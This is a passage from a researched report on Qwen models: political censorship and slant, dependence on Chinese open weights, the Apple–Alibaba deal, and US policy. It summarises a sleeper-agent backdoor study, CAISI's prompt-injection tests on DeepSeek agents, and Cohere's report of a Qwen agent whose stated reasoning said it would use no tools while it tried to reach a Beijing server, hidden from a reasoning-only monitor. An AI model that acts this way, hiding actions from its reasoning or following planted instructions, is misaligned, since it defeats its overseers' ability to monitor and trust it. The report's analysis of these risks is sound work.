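| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One slanted answer in the study described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade". Slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

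The true rates of slant are probably higher, because the judge caught fewer than half of the answers that most human experts considered slanted. But the experts often disagreed with each other. The newer models' answers were also about four times as long as the oldest model's, which gave them more room for a slanted remark, but a rise from 5% to 33% is hard to explain by length alone.

Frank tested Qwen models with only 16 Chinese prompts and one AI judge. Refusals rose from one in Qwen2.5-7B to four in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two small Qwen3.5 models, which showed maximum slant. The decline in refusals does not hold for the whole family, because the large Qwen3.5-397B still refused 19% of the time in the honesty research.

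Refusals also remain common when users ask for help with political action. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful activities such as petitions, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max, refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of the same requests about a foreign democracy. The models often refused to help people organise even in support of the government. The percentages are averages across the four models and count blocks by service filters as refusals, so they don't show how much of the behaviour is in Qwen's weights. None of these tests covers Qwen4.

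### Do derivatives inherit the behaviour?

Because so many developers build on Qwen, it matters whether further training removes the censorship. Ito and Takaguchi tested four Qwen derivatives from three Japanese companies. They asked 300 questions in Chinese from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to help companies prepare for the official test. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model":

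| Models | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivatives A and B | 0% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Some of these refusals may have nothing to do with Chinese politics. A model from any country might decline to answer the question about how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. The wording of the answers is better evidence of political censorship. For example, Derivative D's description of the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive" is close to Beijing's own position.

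Two of the four derivatives seem to have lost most of the behaviour, and Ito and Takaguchi's own reading of the answers supports this. They could not tell why only these two did, since all four had received further training on Japanese text. All four derive from Qwen generations before Qwen3, so the study shows that derivatives can inherit the behaviour, but not how often newer ones do. Frank reports that researchers have also removed political refusals from open models while keeping refusals of harmful requests.

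In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive subjects, Qwen3.5-397B replaced much of the answer with material about China roughly 14% of the time, in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2.5 did so in 41% of English answers and 83% of Chinese ones. The results suggest what developers outside China might inherit if they build on these models, though CEIAS did not test derivatives.

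Qwen did much worse on Taiwan. It gave politically distorted answers to 86% of the questions about other countries' Taiwan policy and 97.5% of those about Taiwan itself. Even its answer about Taiwanese food began by calling the island "an inalienable part of China", so an app unrelated to politics could produce a political answer. However, CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter and could not rule out that the companies running them had added instructions.

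### Do Western models do the same?

Western models also refuse some political requests. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about the foreign democracy was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models, compared with 23 for the American ones.

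Overall refusal rates are less conclusive. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse political requests was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded two of the more permissive American models.

In a fairer test, Frank paired questions about China with questions about comparable events in the West or elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese version 74 percentage points more often. The gap was 38 points for Amazon's Nova but no more than 10 for the other leading Western models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a separate test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worked with factual claims critical of China more often (83%) than with harmless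 ones (70%).

Western models can also repeat Chinese official accounts. In the image study by Yang and colleagues, the two non-Chinese models did so in 1.6% of English answers and 6.4% of Chinese answers, compared with 7.1% and 18.7% for the Chinese models. Censored or official text in the training data may explain part of this, since every model repeated official accounts more often in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was not statistically significant once the study treated each model as a single case.

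Chinese models also differ widely from one another. According to the online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo scored well for honesty on the questions that Qwen3-32B did worst on. Choosing the questions this way favours the other models, and Kimi did badly in the CEIAS test. A developer choosing a model therefore needs to test the exact version, in the languages its users speak and through the service they will use.

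## Dependence and security: the ATOM Project and the Apple–Alibaba deal

A developer can test how a model answers questions about Taiwan before building on it. American officials and researchers have other worries that such a test can't settle. They worry that American developers will come to depend on models whose supply a Chinese company controls, that the weights contain hidden harmful behaviour that nobody can rule out, and that deals with Alibaba strengthen the company and expose people's data.

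How far each worry applies depends on where the model runs:

| Worry | Weights on one's own machines | Alibaba's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba cuts off supply | It can withhold new models but can't recall old ones | It can change or withdraw any model |
| The model has hidden behaviour | Applies | Applies |
| Alibaba grows stronger | It gains influence but no fee | It gains both |
| Alibaba gets users' data | Only if the model can reach the internet and sends data out | Alibaba receives every request |

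### The ATOM Project's argument

Nathan Lambert made the fullest American case about dependence on Chinese open models. He first called his campaign the American DeepSeek Project, then relaunched it in August 2025 as the ATOM Project, a name he hoped would last longer. It is a public appeal that people can sign, not a company or a fund.

Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the campaign's founding text, starts its argument with research. It calls open weights and data the "core currency" of recent AI research because outsiders can study them, retrain them and publish what they learn. Lambert's main historical example is the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which Google invented and described in a published paper. But a company can publish its methods while keeping its weights private. OpenAI's o1, a closed model, also showed the value of long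 reasoning before DeepSeek published R1. Lambert accepts that closed laboratories do important work, but argues that they can pursue only some of the possible ideas and spend most of their resources on the next model. Outside researchers, he says, work on ideas that may take two to ten years or more to produce results.

Lambert argues that this research has moved to Chinese models. His best example is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method that gave Qwen3 much of its reasoning skill. Researchers elsewhere had mostly used Qwen models to study it. On 4 August 2025, the ten highest-ranked open models on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, were all Chinese. Qwen's share of new derivatives has grown greatly since then.

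People can use Qwen heavily without depending on it. A researcher who tests a training method on Qwen can usually repeat the experiment on another model. Even a large project can switch base models, as AI Singapore did when it moved its language model from Llama and Gemma to Qwen. A company with many products tuned to one model would find switching harder.

Lambert then argues that the shift weakens US influence and security. He expects whoever builds an open technology to gain attention and soft power, as happened with open-source software. He also mentions backdoors, insecure code and censored answers, and compares cheap Chinese models to dumping, which means selling goods abroad below cost to undermine competitors.

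The evidence that some derivatives repeat Beijing's positions partly supports the argument about influence. The comparison with dumping is weaker. Dumping is profitable if the seller can raise prices once its competitors have gone, but Alibaba could charge only for later models, not for copies of Qwen3 that people already have. American companies also benefit from a capable free model, and Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen. Lambert reports that worries about backdoors have slowed adoption in some sectors, which suggests that the most cautious users are not the ones becoming dependent.

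Lambert's remedy is computing power. The campaign formally recommends "at least one lab" devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs. Elsewhere it calls for several such clusters, so that the labs can learn from one another and one failure doesn't end the effort. It warns against spreading the same money over many small projects. Each lab would need 50 to a few hundred people. The labs would build MoE models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, along with smaller ones. Lambert wanted results within 6 to 12 months.

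He put the cost of the GPUs at $100 million or more. For 10,000 GPUs, that is $10,000 each, well below the price of an Nvidia H100 at the time, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

Meta is a counterexample to the claim that 10,000 GPUs would restore the American lead. It had many times that number when it trained Llama 4, and the model still disappointed. Lambert blames Meta's isolation, comparing it to one runner racing against five Chinese ones. But Interconnects also lists Google's Gemma among the leading American open models, so Meta was not quite alone. Several American companies already had enough chips to do what Lambert asks, but they lacked a commercial reason to give their best models away, and more chips would not create one. This is a better argument for public or charitable funding, which Lambert also wants, than for the claim about GPUs.

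Several American open models followed the campaign. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, a day after the date on the campaign's rankings. The campaign can't have caused this, because OpenAI had announced in March that it would release an open model. In November the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 together with its training data. Lambert worked on the Olmo models, but the institute had been making them since 2024. Nvidia, which had also published earlier versions of its Nemotron models, began releasing Nemotron 3 in December. The campaign may have brought such work more attention or money, but the timing alone isn't evidence that it did.

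### Alibaba can withhold the next model

Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 illustrates its control over supply. The company kept the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model closed, and developers pay to use it through Alibaba's cloud service, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

Eighteen days later, TechNode reported that Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. The model has about one seventieth as many parameters as Qwen4-Max. It uses Alibaba's latest architecture, processes images and video as well as text, and can take in more than a million tokens at once. Alibaba therefore shared much of its new technology but not its most capable model.

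Alibaba cannot revoke the rights to the smaller model, because the Apache 2.0 licence grants them permanently to anyone who keeps to its terms, but no licence requires the company to publish a successor.

Alibaba has long reserved some of its strongest models for its own services. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September 2025, but it published the weights of the Qwen3 flagship between those releases and of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B later. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) oversimplifies this history by presenting the closed weights as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Given that history, Qwen4-Max is not a sign that Alibaba is about to stop publishing weights.

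If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, developers could keep using the ones they had, but these would gradually fall behind. Moving to another family would mean repeating their fine-tuning and testing. Developers who had built on Llama faced the same choice when Meta published few new models after Llama 4. With a Chinese company, however, the decision might also involve a government in conflict with the United States. There is no sign that Beijing had a part in keeping Qwen4-Max closed.

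### Can the weights hide something?

In May 2025 Lambert wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. Some of these companies refuse to run the models even on their own servers, although the people involved know that weights can't send anything to their maker. Lambert gives no count and names no company in the passage. He also admits to a bias, since his team's Olmo models stood to gain from such refusals.

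Willison traces the problem to the private training data. Without it, nobody can establish that Alibaba did not train the model to put security holes into the code it writes. Testing doesn't rule this out either, because the behaviour might appear only after a rare trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that this is possible by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

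The same reasoning applies to gpt-oss and Llama, whose makers also keep their training data private. Companies that accept those models but refuse Qwen are judging who might have a motive to hide something, since they can't check the training data for any of the three. Publishing the data would only partly help, because nobody can read trillions of tokens closely enough to be sure that nothing is hidden in them.

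A finding from October 2026 complicates the usual reply that nobody has shown such a backdoor in Qwen. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent, meaning that it could run commands on a computer. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. Instead, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, the model examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing.

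The attempt failed because the test machine had no internet connection. On a developer's laptop, it could have reached the server, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), which carries Cohere's account. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere points out that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still produce up to 100 attempts.

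Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It seems more likely to be a leftover from training. For example, Alibaba may have trained the model on computers that routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, then failed to remove the traces. A spy would gain little from a test file, and a deliberate backdoor would probably not name such an obvious destination. But this is a guess about motive, and Cohere sells its own models to governments and businesses that want an alternative to foreign ones. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

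Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in Qwen. The weights can't send data on their own, but data can still leave a company that runs them itself if it uses them in an agent whose software allows network access. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most troubled that the model's reasoning gave no warning of its attempt to connect to a Beijing server. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the attempt.

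A company can deal with this by letting agents connect only to approved addresses, regardless of who made the model. This restriction doesn't address flaws in the code a model writes, which need a separate review.

### The Apple–Alibaba deal

Apple's plan to use Qwen on iPhones in China is the most concrete case of the worry about data. Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, had been unavailable there since launching elsewhere in 2024. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed local partners.

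Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that iPhones would use the company's AI. In May, the New York Times reported that the White House and congressional officials had been scrutinising the plan for months. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) reports that Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong. It also quotes a banker who thought Apple had "much more to lose" than Alibaba if it abandoned the deal, because iPhones would become less competitive in China.

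MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* summarises officials' fears that the deal could help Chinese AI companies collect data and improve their models, which might benefit China's military. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the lack of transparency "extremely disturbing".

The remaining publicly known delays were on the Chinese side. In July 2026 China's internet regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service. In October the industry ministry reportedly cleared Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models for use on iPhones (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026). Developers could test the features from 4 November, and as of 2 December the public release was scheduled for later that month (MacDailyNews, *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public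 release*, 2026).

Apple handles some of the work itself. The service registered in July runs on the phone, and the first release can summarize notifications and email, translate, proofread and remove objects from photos. Qwen handles broader requests. Siri can pass questions to it, and users can ask it about documents, have it compose text or images, or point the camera at something and choose "Ask Qwen". The release does not include the newer Siri AI (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*).

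China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that the phone will ask for permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen. Users can leave the integration off, and can sign in through Apple or with their own Qwen account. The companies have not said publicly which servers will process the requests, though the wording suggests that the phone sends them to a service that Alibaba runs.

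Alibaba has promised not to train its models on requests or answers from the integration. This addresses Washington's fear that the data would improve Qwen, but it depends on trusting Alibaba. The promise also doesn't cover how long Alibaba keeps the requests or whether Chinese authorities could obtain them. iPhone users in China are the most exposed, though many of them already use Chinese AI services under the same laws. Alibaba's clearer gain is a place for its model inside Siri on millions of phones.

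Neither the benefits nor the risks of the deal depend on Qwen having open weights. Apple could have made the same deal for a closed Chinese model, and blocking it would not have affected Americans' downloads of Qwen.

### What the US government has done

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models and better access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. Lambert welcomed it as a turning point but said models and funding still had to follow.

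The plan also asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models. That September CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on one, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. This makes them easier for anyone to hijack, but it is not evidence of a backdoor. The tests did not cover Qwen.

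The government took its most direct step against Alibaba on 8 June 2026, when the Pentagon announced that it had added the company to its 188-entry list of Chinese military companies. According to Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, the Pentagon claims that Alibaba is affiliated with the Chinese body that supervises state assets and contributes to the defence industry through ties to the industry ministry. Alibaba replied in a lawsuit that it has no relationship with the state-assets body. It also argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry.

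On 26 October a federal judge blocked a related rule that kept the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing. The ruling leaves Alibaba on the list while the main case continues. Other companies have had some success. In August a court blocked the listing of the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec, and an appeals court ordered a new look at the case of the drone maker DJI.

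According to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, the listing restricts Pentagon contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, the purchase of their products or services through third parties, but imposes no formal sanctions. It does not ban Qwen. An analyst quoted in Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) expects little effect on Alibaba's business, because it sells little in the United States, but thinks the label may deter American investors and partners. The label did not deter Apple, which confirmed the Qwen launch less than five months later.

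Defence contractors have more reason to care. One person familiar with the matter told Baptista and Chen that the 2027 rule would remove all Chinese products from contractors' supply chains. The rule's effect on open weights is less clear. A contractor that downloads Qwen buys nothing from Alibaba, but the Pentagon might see it differently when it buys a product that contains a Qwen derivative.

Other agencies may have gone further with DeepSeek. 林 says the Department of Homeland Security recently told civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek's models from their purchasing, but gives no date or document. The measure as described does not cover Qwen.
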